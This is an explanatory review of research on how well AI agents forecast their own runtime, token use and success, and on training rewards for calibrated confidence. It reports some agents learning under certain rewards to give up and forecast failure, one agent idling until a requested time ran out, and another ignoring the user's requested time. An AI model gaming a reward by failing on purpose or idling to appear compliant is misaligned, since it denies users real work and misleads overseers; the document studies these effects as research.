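Models have some rough knowledge of how long work takes people. Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 estimated how long a person would need for each of 1,000 tasks from open-source software projects, given only the task's title and description. On a logarithmic scale, its estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the recorded times, compared with 0.67 for estimates by the developers, who knew the code and had seen how long similar tasks took. Sonnet overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, and more often than not its estimates were too long.

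A model estimates task length better when it has a record of the work. In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, a model estimated how long the tasks in recorded coding sessions would take a person. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.83 with human estimates, but the comparison used only 34 samples and did not include measured times.

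Models have few measured task times to learn from. *Software task estimation using LLMs is fake research*, a post on the software engineering blog Shape of Code, cites two public datasets that pair task descriptions with the time each task took. They have 10,000 and 62,000 rows, which is very small compared with the amount of public source code. The times are also for people, so an agent that learned from them would still have to convert its estimates from human time to its own.

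### Short tasks without tools

Garikaparthi tested that conversion on 68 tasks in seven categories, including code generation, debugging, summarizing and creative writing. The model estimated how many seconds each task would take and then did it, which usually took between 1 and 90 seconds. The ratio in the table is the estimate divided by the actual duration.

| | Median ratio | Correlation between estimate and duration |
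|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.11 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 3.60 | 0.35 |
| OLMo3-7B | 0.55 | −0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.78 | 0.18 |

GPT-5 and GPT-4o usually gave estimates several times too long, though their estimates tended to be longer for tasks that took longer. For OLMo and Qwen, small open models run on the researcher's own hardware, the median ratios of estimated to actual time were closer to 1, but neither model's estimates correlated significantly with actual times. OLMo's median ratio was 1.79 on easy tasks and 0.39 on very hard ones, as expected if its estimates barely changed with task length.

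GPT-5's overestimates shrank when it reasoned for longer. Its median ratio of estimated to actual time was 7.8 at the lowest reasoning setting and 3.8 at the highest. Garikaparthi argues that the ratio fell because the extra reasoning slowed the model down, which brought its actual times closer to its estimates, which were on the scale of human working times, and not because its self-knowledge improved.

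He makes a similar argument about Qwen, whose optional thinking mode made its output three to five times as long. His figures suggest that the model's estimates took some account of the extra reasoning, although he concludes that they took none. If runtimes had grown three to five times and the estimates had stayed the same, the median ratio would have fallen from 0.78 to between 0.16 and 0.26. It fell only to 0.59, so the estimates must have grown as well, though not by enough.

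### Which of two tasks takes longer?

A model that misjudges how many seconds tasks take might still rank them correctly by duration. The models ordered randomly chosen pairs almost perfectly. Garikaparthi considered this test too easy because one task often took two to four times as long as the other, so he picked 26 harder pairs. In 11 of them, the task labeled harder was supposed to finish sooner. For example, writing FizzBuzz, a standard beginner's exercise, took 4.7 seconds, while the supposedly simpler task of swapping two variables took 20.3 seconds.

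GPT-5 got only two of these 11 pairs right. Guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time, so the model was probably judging duration by how hard the task sounded. The other three models got five or six right, about as many as guessing would get.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. If four models guessed at random, there would be about a 12% chance that at least one scored two or lower. In four of the 11 pairs, the two times differ by less than 8%, and in one of those the harder task was slightly slower on average, so even a model that knew its own speed perfectly could easily pick the wrong task. The near-perfect results on random pairs also matter, because someone scheduling ordinary work would face pairs more like those. Judging by apparent difficulty is a useful shortcut, but it fails when an easy-sounding request leads to a long answer.

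### Six tasks with tools

Garikaparthi's only test of agents had six tasks, including building a landing page, debugging a project and writing a test suite. GPT-5 finished every task in 41 to 75 seconds, and its forecasts were 6 to 26 times the actual duration. GPT-4o finished two tasks in about ten seconds and overestimated those by factors of 11 and 15. Its other four runs lasted 609 to 616 seconds, and its forecasts were 0.4 to 2 times the actual duration.

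Garikaparthi describes the agents' errors as five- to tenfold, which fits most of GPT-5's runs but not GPT-4o's. Four of GPT-4o's runs ended within seven seconds of each other, apparently because they hit a ten-minute limit. GPT-4o succeeded on only a third of the tasks, so these runs were probably the ones that failed. If so, its forecasts were close to the real durations only because the agent got stuck.

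He also told GPT-5 how far off it had been on one task, then gave it five new ones. Its average overestimate fell from 13.2 times to 2.3 times, though individual estimates were still off by two to four times. The new tasks differed from the earlier ones, which may explain some of the improvement. He advises developers to record how long each kind of task takes instead of relying on the model's own estimate.

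### Current agents on 222 tasks

The best evidence on current agents is AgentTime, which is newer and much larger. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko used 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, including science questions, bug fixes, office work on a computer and reproducing research. They tested Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, all at maximum reasoning effort. The agent forecast how many minutes a task would take, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit.

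| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median forecast | 15 min | 15 min | 15 min |
| Median runtime | 13 min | 10 min | 6 min |
| Forecasts that were too high | 63% | 66% | 83% |
| Typical ratio of forecast to runtime (geometric mean) | 1.3 | 1.4 | about 3 |
| Deviation factor | 2.6 | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Slope of forecast against runtime | 0.89 | 1.12 | 0.89 |

The slopes show that all three agents adjust their forecasts to the task, even though their median forecasts are all 15 minutes. An agent that always answered "15 minutes" would have a slope of 0. When one task takes ten times as long as another, a slope of 0.89 means that the forecast is about 7.8 times as long (10^0.89), and a slope of 1.12 means that it is about 13 times as long.

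Sol's larger deviation factor comes mostly from consistent overestimation, which is easy to correct. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, dividing each agent's forecasts by its typical ratio would give deviation factors of about 2.5 for Fable, 2.8 for Astra and 2.6 for Sol, making the three about equally accurate. Even then, a typical miss on a ten-minute task would be a forecast of around 4 or 25 minutes.

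Most of that remaining error is probably avoidable. If runtimes vary between runs of the same task about as much as costs did in Smékal's experiment, a forecaster who knew each task's typical runtime would have a deviation factor of only about 1.3.

Human developers seem to do better on their own work. For tasks of a few hours, Shape of Code reports that 66% of human estimates were within a factor of two and 95% within a factor of four. On the same bell-curve assumption, that gives a deviation factor of about 1.7. The comparison somewhat favors the developers, since someone who has promised a feature in two hours can adjust the work to fit. AgentTime's agents couldn't do this because they forecast in one session and worked in another.

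### Does the slope hold within one kind of task?

The slope is easier to get right when the tasks range from multiple-choice questions to projects lasting hours. An agent needs little self-knowledge to predict that rebuilding a program will take longer than answering a question, but predicting which of two programs will take longer to rebuild is harder.

In an earlier study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 forecast how long they would take on ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild programs. They made these forecasts just before starting work.

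| | Average forecast | Average runtime | Forecasts within a factor of 1.5 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99 min | 85 min | 64% | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72 min | 17.5 min | 1% | 0.19 |

Both agents estimated that most programs would take roughly an hour and a half, and neither could tell the long jobs from the short ones. Opus looked well calibrated because its runs happened to last about that long. GPT-5.5 worked much faster, so nearly the same estimate was about four times too high. A user who looked only at the share of good forecasts would have wrongly concluded that only Opus knew its own speed.

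The newer agents may be better at this, or the wider range of tasks may hide the same weakness. A slope for each of AgentTime's 18 benchmarks would help show which explanation is right, but Ofengenden and Andriushchenko report only the overall slope.

In another early study, learning more about the program didn't make Opus 5 or Sol consistently more accurate either. They made forecasts from the task description alone, then with the program's documentation, and then with tools to try the program out. Sol's time estimates were already too long and grew longer as it learned more. Trying out a program may show an agent more features to rebuild, but not how quickly it can build them.

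Runtime is also hard to forecast because it depends on when the agent decides it has finished, as well as on the work itself. On these tasks, Sol tended to stop after about 30 minutes, almost regardless of the program, while Opus 5 had a median runtime of 93 minutes and passed more of the tests.

### Whose time does the agent forecast?

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5 and Sol for time estimates in 4,100 fresh sessions, changing only whether the question was about the agent itself or a skilled professional. Fable's estimates for the professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long, so the two agents weren't simply repeating human working times. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the answers by only around 10%, so the difference wasn't just sensitivity to wording.

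Neither agent expected to be faster than a person on short tasks, but on long ones they expected to be roughly ten times faster. In an extreme case, Fable estimated that rebuilding LuaJIT, a fast implementation of the Lua programming language, would take it 480 minutes and would take a person 240,000 minutes, or about two working years. On OSWorld, where the agent operates a desktop computer, both agents expected people to be faster.

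So the agents do convert human time into their own, at least for long tasks. They seem to convert too little for short tasks, where the forecasts in this early study were furthest above the real runtimes. When the agents explained the forecasts of their own runtimes, they listed the technical steps and never mentioned being AI agents. That fits the idea that they imagine a person doing the work and then shorten the time, but a one-sentence explanation is weak evidence of how a model arrived at a number.

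### Looking back with and without a clock

After a run, an agent can often work out from the record how long the run took. Tool results include lines such as "Finished in 2.34s", and file listings show when the agent created each file. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked the three agents about their finished runs on 23 tasks, removing information in stages. With an elapsed-time tool, the agents' answers were almost exact. The agents were about as accurate as in an ordinary session when they had no tools, and also when they saw only a reconstructed transcript.

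With timestamps and other time cues removed from that transcript, Sol's deviation factor rose from 1.07 to 5.38. Fable's nearly doubled and Astra's grew to about two and a half times its earlier value, both reaching about 2.6. Astra at first gave no number in 29 of its 46 answers, which was reasonable, but the researchers asked again for its best estimate.

The loss of timestamps may not explain the whole increase, because this last stage also removed the agents' encrypted reasoning. Ten of the 23 tasks were difficult science questions, where reasoning takes up most of the time and leaves few other traces. Without those questions, the deviation factors were only 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra. An agent that can see a long series of commands can apparently make a reasonable estimate of the time from the amount of work, even without timestamps.

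Counting the visible events in a run indicates its runtime about as well as the agent's own estimate afterward. In an early study of 200 runs per harness, the event count had a correlation of 0.91 with runtime in Claude Code, compared with 0.86 for the agents' estimates. In Codex, both correlations were about 0.5.

*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) also found that language models judge elapsed time by the amount of text. Models could often tell which of two exchanges had lasted longer from the length of the text alone, and most did better with timestamps. When the timestamps conflicted with the text length, ordinary language models did much worse, but reasoning models still did well. Adding timestamps to tool results should therefore improve an agent's account of how long past steps took, but it doesn't give the agent any experience of a task it hasn't started.

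### Working for a requested time

Keeping to a schedule is a different skill from forecasting. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko added one instruction to each task, asking the agent to work for the full length of a set period, which ranged from one minute to 60 hours. Each agent did each task three times with a different period each time, and the longest was typically 16 times the shortest.

| | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
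|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
| Deviation factor from the requested time | 2.86 | 1.77 | 1.18 |
| Increase in runtime when asked for 16 times as long on the same task | 1.9 times | 5.0 times | 12.1 times |

When asked to work for a set time, Astra missed by a factor of only 1.18, although its forecasts were off by a factor of 2.9. This is probably because an agent with a clock can keep checking it and decide whether to continue, without having to predict anything. Fable also had a clock, but it mostly ignored the requested time and worked for as long as the task needed. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, it thought for ten minutes before first checking the time and answered after 15 minutes.

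The difference comes mainly from the model. When the researchers ran Fable in Codex and Astra in Claude Code, Astra still followed requested times far more closely. Fable did respond to requested times on open-ended work, such as improving a program's score in an optimization contest.

An agent can finish on time without working the whole time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko read the transcripts of 49 runs in which Astra finished on time on tasks involving tools. Near the end, it was still improving the result or running a necessary job in 11 runs and rechecking earlier work in 24. In the other 14, it sat idle until the time was up. Those 14 were the only ones in which it did so among the 158 Astra runs that they could classify.

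Working longer usually didn't help either. Astra ran about 12 times as long when asked to work for the longest time as when asked for the shortest, but its score improved on only 23% of tasks. There were exceptions, such as one computer-use task where Fable scored 36% when asked to work for 15 minutes and 100% when asked for 60. A user with a deadline can get an answer from Astra on time by asking for one, but still won't know whether the task needs that much time.

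### The planning fallacy in reverse

People usually make the opposite mistake and underestimate how long their work will take. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for expecting one's own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects have run late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994), 37 psychology students predicted when they would submit their final-year theses. On average they predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, and fewer than a third finished by their predicted date. Even when they imagined everything going as badly as possible, their average prediction was only 48.6 days.

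The students' forecasts were still informative. Students who expected to take longer generally did, and the correlation between predicted and actual days was 0.77. Multiplying every forecast by a constant would make both the students' and Sol's forecasts much more accurate, but the constant would be above 1 for the students and about one-third for Sol.

Buehler and colleagues found that people who were planning their own work thought almost entirely about how they would complete it and rarely about past delays. Reminding them of their past experience didn't remove the optimistic bias in their forecasts unless they also had to connect that experience to the new task. Even then, their forecasts were no more accurate, because some were too long and others too short.

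In the last study, students predicted when they would finish a computer assignment, and other students observed and made predictions about them. The students doing the assignment expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5 days, which was too long, and were much more likely to mention past performance and possible obstacles.

An agent forecasting its own runtime may be more like one of these observers. It has no memory of its previous runs unless the harness supplies one, and it has learned how long tasks take largely from accounts of other people's work. The analogy is limited, because the observers were right to think that the work would take longer than planned, whereas the agents seem to misjudge how fast they are.

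The contrast with people also depends on the length of the task. *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration* (Roy and Christenfeld, 2008) found that, for tasks of 1 to 15 minutes, people tended to overestimate those under two minutes and underestimate longer ones. Agents and people may therefore both overestimate how long quick questions take. On tasks of around ten minutes, which were typical in AgentTime, people would be more likely to underestimate. The thesis forecasts aren't strictly comparable with either, because a student's 55 days include other courses, sleep and procrastination, while an agent's runtime is mostly continuous work.

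### Too many minutes, too few tokens

Agents overestimate how many minutes a task will take, but in the experiments described earlier they underestimated how many tokens they would use. These errors seem contradictory, since longer runs normally use more tokens. The explanation below is an inference, because there seems to be no published test in which the same agents forecast both time and tokens for the same runs.

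The two errors can coexist because different things drive the two totals. Roughly,

runtime ≈ tokens written × seconds per token + time spent waiting for tools

Re-reading the history adds a lot to the token count but much less to the runtime, because of caching. An agent that leaves re-reading out of its estimates will therefore forecast far too few tokens, but the omission won't shorten its time forecast much.

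The 20-step run from the previous section starts with 10,000 tokens and adds 2,000 at every step. The agent reads 580,000 tokens in total, but only 48,000 of them are new. If it counts each piece of text once, it will forecast 48,000, about a twelfth of the true figure. It might also assume that a developer would spend an hour on the bug, and forecast half that because it expects to be faster. If it then finishes in ten minutes, the same plan has produced a token forecast that is far too low and a time forecast that is three times too high.

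Failing to count re-read text can't fully explain why agents' token forecasts are too low, since Lin and colleagues' agents usually guessed too low even when re-read text was excluded. Planning for no mistakes could explain the remaining error, but it should lower time forecasts too. For a time forecast to be too high, the agent must overestimate the time per step by a larger factor than it underestimates the number of steps. If it plans six steps but needs eight, and allows four times the actual time for each, its forecast is 0.75 × 4 = 3 times the actual total.

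The time forecasts come from newer agents and a much wider range of tasks than the token forecasts, so part of the contrast might disappear in a direct comparison. Fable and Astra typically overestimated by factors of 1.3 and 1.4, much less than GPT-5's factor of six. They may predict their own speed better, but they may also just work more slowly, which was apparently the reason GPT-5's overestimate shrank when it reasoned for longer. AgentTime ran its agents at maximum reasoning effort, and in a faster mode the same forecasts might be much too high.

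An agent's time forecast can make a quick job look too slow to delegate, while its token forecast makes an expensive job look cheap. To test the explanation directly, researchers could ask an agent to forecast its minutes, new tokens and total tokens before the same run, then ask again after telling it either its speed in tokens per second or how re-reading adds to the total. If the explanation is right, knowing its speed should mainly improve the forecast of minutes, and the reminder about re-reading should mainly improve the forecast of total tokens.

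## Can agents be trained to forecast their own outcomes?

Ordinary training does little to reward accurate forecasts. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program checks the result, and the training algorithm makes highly rewarded behavior more likely. Let Y be 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, and let c be the agent's stated confidence. If the reward is just Y, an agent that succeeds gets the same reward whether it stated 5% or 95% confidence.

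In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, this way on questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. It answered 63% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with the same accuracy that reported 100% confidence in every answer would get the same calibration error and AUROC, because its confidence would be 37 points too high and would never vary.

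Training on correctness alone doesn't always raise confidence. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured a 3-billion-parameter model's confidence on questions it got wrong. On one set of factual questions, its confidence averaged 88% when it answered from memory and 95% after reinforcement learning with a search tool. On competition mathematics, its average confidence fell from 97% to 87% after reinforcement learning with a tool for running code. They suggest the tools had different effects because faulty code produces error messages, while a search nearly always returns something, even if it doesn't answer the question.

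### Rewarding an honest probability

Suppose the reward is 1 − (c − Y)² instead, which is 1 minus the Brier penalty for a single forecast. If the true chance of success is p, the earlier formula for the expected penalty gives

expected reward = 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²

The agent's expected reward is therefore highest when it states the true probability, c = p. If its chance of success is 30%, its average reward is 0.79 when it states 30% and 0.43 when it states 90%. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

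On its own, this reward would also pay an agent to fail. An honest agent earns 1 − p(1 − p), which is 0.75 when its chance of success is 50% but 1 when it is certain to fail. Damani and colleagues therefore kept the reward for success and subtracted the forecasting error:

reward = Y − (c − Y)²

An honest model's average reward is now p − p(1 − p) = p², which always rises with its chance of success. Some proper scoring rules lack this property. If the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome replaces the squared error, an honest model with a 50% chance of success averages 0.5 + ln 0.5 = −0.19, while one that deliberately fails and predicts failure with certainty gets 0.

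With the new reward, calibration error on multi-paragraph questions was 0.03 instead of 0.37, and AUROC was 0.69 instead of 0.50. The model still answered 62% correctly. On mathematics problems, after separate training, calibration error was 0.10 instead of 0.26. Some of the benefit carried over to kinds of questions the model hadn't trained on, where calibration error was 0.21 instead of 0.46, though 0.21 is still large.

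The new model also wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number. Asking the conventionally trained model for such an analysis reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Leaving the analysis out of the new model's replies raised its error only to 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

### When the agent learns to give up

Damani and colleagues' model judged its own finished answers. Xuan and colleagues tried the same reward on three small agents that searched for information over several turns. Calibration improved greatly, but accuracy was lower than with ordinary training in eight of nine comparisons. On one set of questions, the smallest agent had an accuracy of 22% and an AUROC of 0.94 with this reward, compared with 43% and 0.60 with ordinary training.

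The formula for expected reward suggests why. Near zero, p² is almost flat, so an agent that has a 10% chance of success and forecasts honestly earns 0.01 on average, compared with 0 for giving up and forecasting failure. If only success were rewarded, it would earn 0.10 on average. Giving up is never the best policy in theory, but a training algorithm that learns from a limited number of noisy attempts may settle on it. An agent that gives up on hard questions and forecasts failure on them will also have an excellent AUROC, so the success rate has to be reported alongside it.

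Xuan and colleagues then designed a reward under which any correct answer earns at least 1 and any wrong answer at most 0. If it gives equal weight β to the confidence errors on right and wrong answers, it simplifies to

reward = (1 + β)Y − β(c − Y)²

An agent that honestly reports its chance of success, p, earns p + βp² on average, so even a small chance is worth pursuing. In all nine comparisons, accuracy was now either higher than with ordinary training or less than one point lower. But calibration improved less than with Damani and colleagues' reward. For the smallest agent on the same questions, the calibration error was 0.30, compared with 0.53 after ordinary training and 0.09 with Damani and colleagues' reward.

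### Scoring every step of a run

Rewarding an agent for its current answer doesn't directly teach it to forecast how a long run will end, so Hathidara had a Qwen2.5-7B agent state, at every step, its confidence that the whole run would succeed. The run's outcome was then used to label all of those statements. If the run failed, a confidence of 80% at step 2 scored 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, even if the action at that step had been sensible.

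The forecast at each step needs its own score. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) shows that a Brier score based on one number combining all of a run's forecasts encourages accuracy only in that number. If the combined number were the average, an agent that alternated between 0% and 100% could score the same as one that forecast 50% at every step.

The agent worked in three text environments: ALFWorld (household tasks), TextWorld (adventure games) and WebShop (a simulated online store). In the first experiment, it trained offline, learning from recorded runs rather than acting on its own decisions. It was rewarded partly for copying the recorded action and partly for the accuracy of its confidence figure. The table gives the AUROC across all steps of new recorded runs.

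| | ALFWorld | TextWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, untrained | 0.517 | 0.578 | 0.462 |
| Stated confidence, trained | 0.681 | 0.722 | 0.850 |
| Step number and output length alone | 0.787 | 0.855 | 0.799 |
| Untrained confidence, after removing the effect of both | 0.534 | 0.479 | 0.509 |
| Trained confidence, after removing the effect of both | 0.626 | 0.677 | 0.811 |

The untrained agent often left out the confidence figure, and Hathidara counted each omission as 50%. On steps where the agent gave one, its AUROC was 0.61 in ALFWorld and 0.62 in TextWorld. Some of the apparent improvement therefore came from learning to give a figure at all.

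The third row of the table shows a bigger problem. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output beat the trained agent in two of the three environments. This is possible because failed runs tend to last longer. Suppose a successful run takes 7 steps and a failed one takes 30. Every step after the seventh comes from the failed run, so a forecaster whose confidence falls with each step gets an AUROC of 0.88 without any information about the work.

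The trained agent still scores clearly above chance in all three environments after controlling for step number and length, so it had learned more than the effect of those two factors. The gain is largest in WebShop, but the test data there included only about 20 successful steps, so the AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from 0.77 to 0.91.

The untrained model apparently had useful information that its stated confidence didn't reflect. Hathidara also measured how widely the model spread its probability over possible next tokens, a sign of uncertainty. A narrower spread predicted success with an AUROC of 0.74 in ALFWorld, 0.67 in TextWorld and 0.81 in WebShop, much better than the untrained agent's stated confidence did. Training may have worked partly by teaching the model to use this information in its forecasts.

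The choice of scoring rule made little difference to how well forecasts ranked successes above failures. Six rewards gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88 on WebShop, including 1 − |c − Y|, which isn't proper and gives the highest expected reward for stating 0% or 100%. Since AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts, these results don't show that all six rewards produce accurate percentages.

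### Training on live runs

In the second experiment, the agent learned from its own attempts in ALFWorld. The algorithm ran each training task six times and compared each attempt with the group's average:

learning signal = (Y − average Y) + (r − average r)

Here r is the reward for the confidence figure at a given step. Y + r is the sum that Damani and colleagues used, apart from small bonuses and a constant. Agents that learn by repeated attempts already produce the outcomes that serve as labels, so no one has to collect them separately.

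Hathidara trained four versions with different confidence rewards, plus a control version. The control was rewarded for success and for giving a confidence figure in the right format, but not for the figure's accuracy. He then tested all five versions on 128 new tasks. "Early" in the table means the first three steps.

| | Untrained | Control | Four confidence rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that succeeded | 20.1% | 18.8% | 18.9% to 20.3% |
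| Average confidence, all steps | 47.5% | 47.4% | 8% to 16% |
| Calibration error, all steps | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.05 to 0.12 |
| Brier score, all steps | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 to 0.05 |
| Early AUROC, all comparisons | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.74 to 0.79 |
| Early AUROC, between tasks | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.85 to 0.90 |
| Early AUROC, within the same task | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.59 to 0.66 |
| AUROC within the same task and step number, all steps | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.61 to 0.69 |

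The agents' success rate stayed at about 20%, so they didn't learn to give up. Their calibration improved a lot, but as Hathidara points out, much of the improvement came from learning the base rate. Failed runs lasted much longer than successful ones, so only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful runs. Forecasting a 5% chance of success at every step would give a Brier score of about 0.05, as good as the trained agents' score. Over the first three steps, the trained agents scored between 0.14 and 0.16, at best slightly better than the 0.16 from always forecasting a 20% chance.

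Some of the remaining overconfidence was built into the rewards. To keep the agent from always answering near 0% or 100%, one version added a bonus of 0.1 × 4c(1 − c), which is largest at 50%. Adding this to 1 − (c − Y)² moves the best answer from p to

c = (p + 0.2)/1.4

When an agent has a 5% chance of success, it gets the most reward by stating about 18%. The version with this reward stated 16% on average. The two versions whose bonus instead rewarded confidence far from the group's average stated about 8%.

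### Is the task hard, or is the attempt going badly?

The table's different AUROCs matter because an agent can forecast well without detecting how its current attempt is going. Suppose an agent attempts an easy task and a hard task four times each, succeeding three times on the easy one and once on the hard one. It forecasts an 80% chance of success throughout every easy attempt and 20% throughout every hard one. Comparing every successful attempt with every failed one across both tasks gives an AUROC of 0.75. Within either task, the AUROC is 0.5, because the agent gives the same forecast for successes and failures.

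The within-task tests are those described earlier, and the strictest also matches the step number. Hathidara's between-task test replaces each forecast with the average forecast for its task, so it measures only how well the agent can tell which tasks are hard.

Training most clearly improved the agent's ability to recognize hard tasks at the first step. It raised first-step AUROC from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70, while the control stayed at 0.57. In a separate check on 64 tasks, the untrained agent's most likely answer at the first step was exactly 50% every time. When comparing attempts at the same task, every version remained near chance at the first step. By the third step, even the untrained agent could tell hard tasks from easy ones quite well, so training mainly helped the agent do this earlier.

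Training didn't make the agents measurably better at telling a good attempt from a bad one. The early within-task score, which Hathidara had chosen in advance as his main measure, was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it, depending on the reward. These scores are hard to compare because only tasks with both successes and failures count, so each score comes from a different set of 15 to 20 tasks. On the 7 to 13 tasks that qualified both before and after training, the score fell slightly with all four rewards. On the strictest test, the changes were between −0.03 and +0.05. None of these differences was statistically significant.

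With so few tasks, a modest improvement could have gone undetected. It is also unclear how much improvement was possible, because attempts at the same task look nearly identical in their first few steps. *Divergent Paths* (2026) addresses this problem with a separate predictor that can compare an unfinished attempt with a few completed attempts at the same task.

Live training in TextWorld gave a more hopeful but fragile result. On tasks that could be compared before and after training, the within-task AUROC rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three. But the trained agent averaged only 0.51 over those three steps, about the same as chance and the control's 0.52, and there was no improvement over whole runs. Hathidara says he can't separate the effect of the confidence reward from that of giving a confidence figure more reliably.

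### Acting only on confident steps

Hathidara also tested whether someone could use the forecasts to decide when to trust the agent. Among the 10% of early steps with the most confident forecasts, the share from runs that eventually succeeded was 49% for the untrained agent, 47% for the control and between 56% and 66% for the four trained versions. Among the most confident 25%, the share rose from 36% to between 42% and 45%.

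The benefit disappeared when he selected whole tasks. Among the half of tasks with the highest average early confidence, 36% of runs succeeded with the untrained agent and 35% to 36% with the trained ones. Training therefore helps a system that must act on a forecast from a single step, particularly the first, but not one that can average forecasts from several early steps and attempts before choosing tasks.

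These results come from sorting completed runs, so they don't show what would happen if the system handed the remaining work to someone else. Within the most confident 10% of steps, higher confidence didn't consistently mean a higher success rate, so a cutoff somewhat below the agent's maximum confidence would be safer.

### Training forecasts of remaining work

Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to forecast the remaining tokens in a small version of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, with one box on a 6-by-6 grid. They first used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce correct answers, on 794 examples from recorded runs. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a range that contained the true number of remaining tokens earned up to 1.8 points, depending on its width, and a correct answer of "impossible" earned 0.2. They don't report which model produced the recorded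 runs, so the trained model may have been forecasting another model's work.

Fine-tuning alone raised the accuracy of the feasibility forecasts from 25.5% to about 90%. This gain is less impressive than it looks, because half of the test cases were impossible and always answering "impossible" would have been 50% accurate. The untrained model did worse, probably because many of its replies weren't in a valid format. Lin and colleagues conclude that it already had the ability and needed to learn how to express it. But the model could have learned something new about the puzzle from the hundreds of labeled examples used in fine-tuning.

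Predicting ranges was harder. For a version trained on ranges that extended 30% either side of the true amount, coverage rose from 10.5% before training to 37% after fine-tuning and 47% after reinforcement learning. The midpoint of its range was typically off by 28%. Wider ranges easily raised coverage, and a version trained on ranges that extended 1,000 tokens either side reached 97%. But the whole puzzle had a budget of only 2,500 tokens, and the midpoint was typically off by 183%.

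Reinforcement learning without fine-tuning failed. Two of the three versions trained this way learned to answer "impossible" every time, which earned 0.10 points per test case, compared with 0.02 for the untrained model, and didn't require learning to forecast. The third learned to give single numbers instead of the required ranges.

Lin and colleagues also trained the same model in their other environments. The table shows the results after both stages of training.

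| | Feasibility accuracy | Coverage | Typical error of the range's midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 90% | 47% | 28% |
| Warehouse (cost in dollars) | 85% | 79% | 16% |
| Search-R1 | 56% | 57% | 9% |
| SWE-bench | 29% | 0% | no usable ranges |

The 47% therefore applies to Sokoban and is not a general limit. The good results in the warehouse may be partly due to its fixed number of steps and recurring costs. On SWE-bench, the only programming task of the four, the model gave a validly formatted answer 53% of the time and never produced a range that could be scored.

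The skill also transferred poorly. In each of three tests, a model of 4 to 8 billion parameters trained on either Sokoban or Search-R1 forecast runs of the other task. It earned only 17% to 36% of the reward it had earned on its original task. In two of the three tests, none of its ranges contained the true amount, so under the scoring rule above, all its reward came from correctly answering "impossible".

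### Would this work for larger agents?

All the trained forecasters described here were small open models, and most worked in simple environments. Hathidara's agent chose from a list of allowed actions, wrote at most 48 tokens per step and stopped after 30 steps. A coding agent, by contrast, has to decide what to write and can spend hours on a repair. When Hathidara repeated the ALFWorld training with a 14-billion-parameter model, AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73, a difference within the margin of error.

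A larger model might benefit more from this training because it understands more of what happens during a run, but it might also start with better forecasts and have less to gain. Labels take more compute to collect when coding runs are long, although a developer that already uses reinforcement learning on such tasks could use the same runs to score the forecasts.

Companies may already reward accurate forecasts when they train their most capable agents. If they did so for GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5, it didn't prevent the severe overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found when those models judged finished patches.

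## Do outside predictors do better than the agent itself?

Most people who use an agent can't retrain it, but they can forecast its work without asking it. Even a crude outside forecast of success can be more accurate than the agent's own. In the experiments of Kaddour and colleagues and of Suvarna and colleagues, using each agent's overall success rate as the forecast for every task would have given a better Brier score than the agent's own forecasts did. But those success rates were calculated from the same tasks the agents were forecasting. A user has to estimate the rate from earlier tasks, so the forecast's accuracy depends on how closely those tasks resemble the new one.

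### A success curve from past tasks

One way to match tasks is by length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* shows how agents' success rates fall as tasks get longer, measured by the time a human expert needs. METR uses over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it timed professionals on most of them. Each agent makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, the curve uses the logarithm of the human time. Doubling a task's length therefore changes the odds of success by the same factor whether the task takes minutes or hours. Written as a formula, the curve is

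P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task would take a person, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

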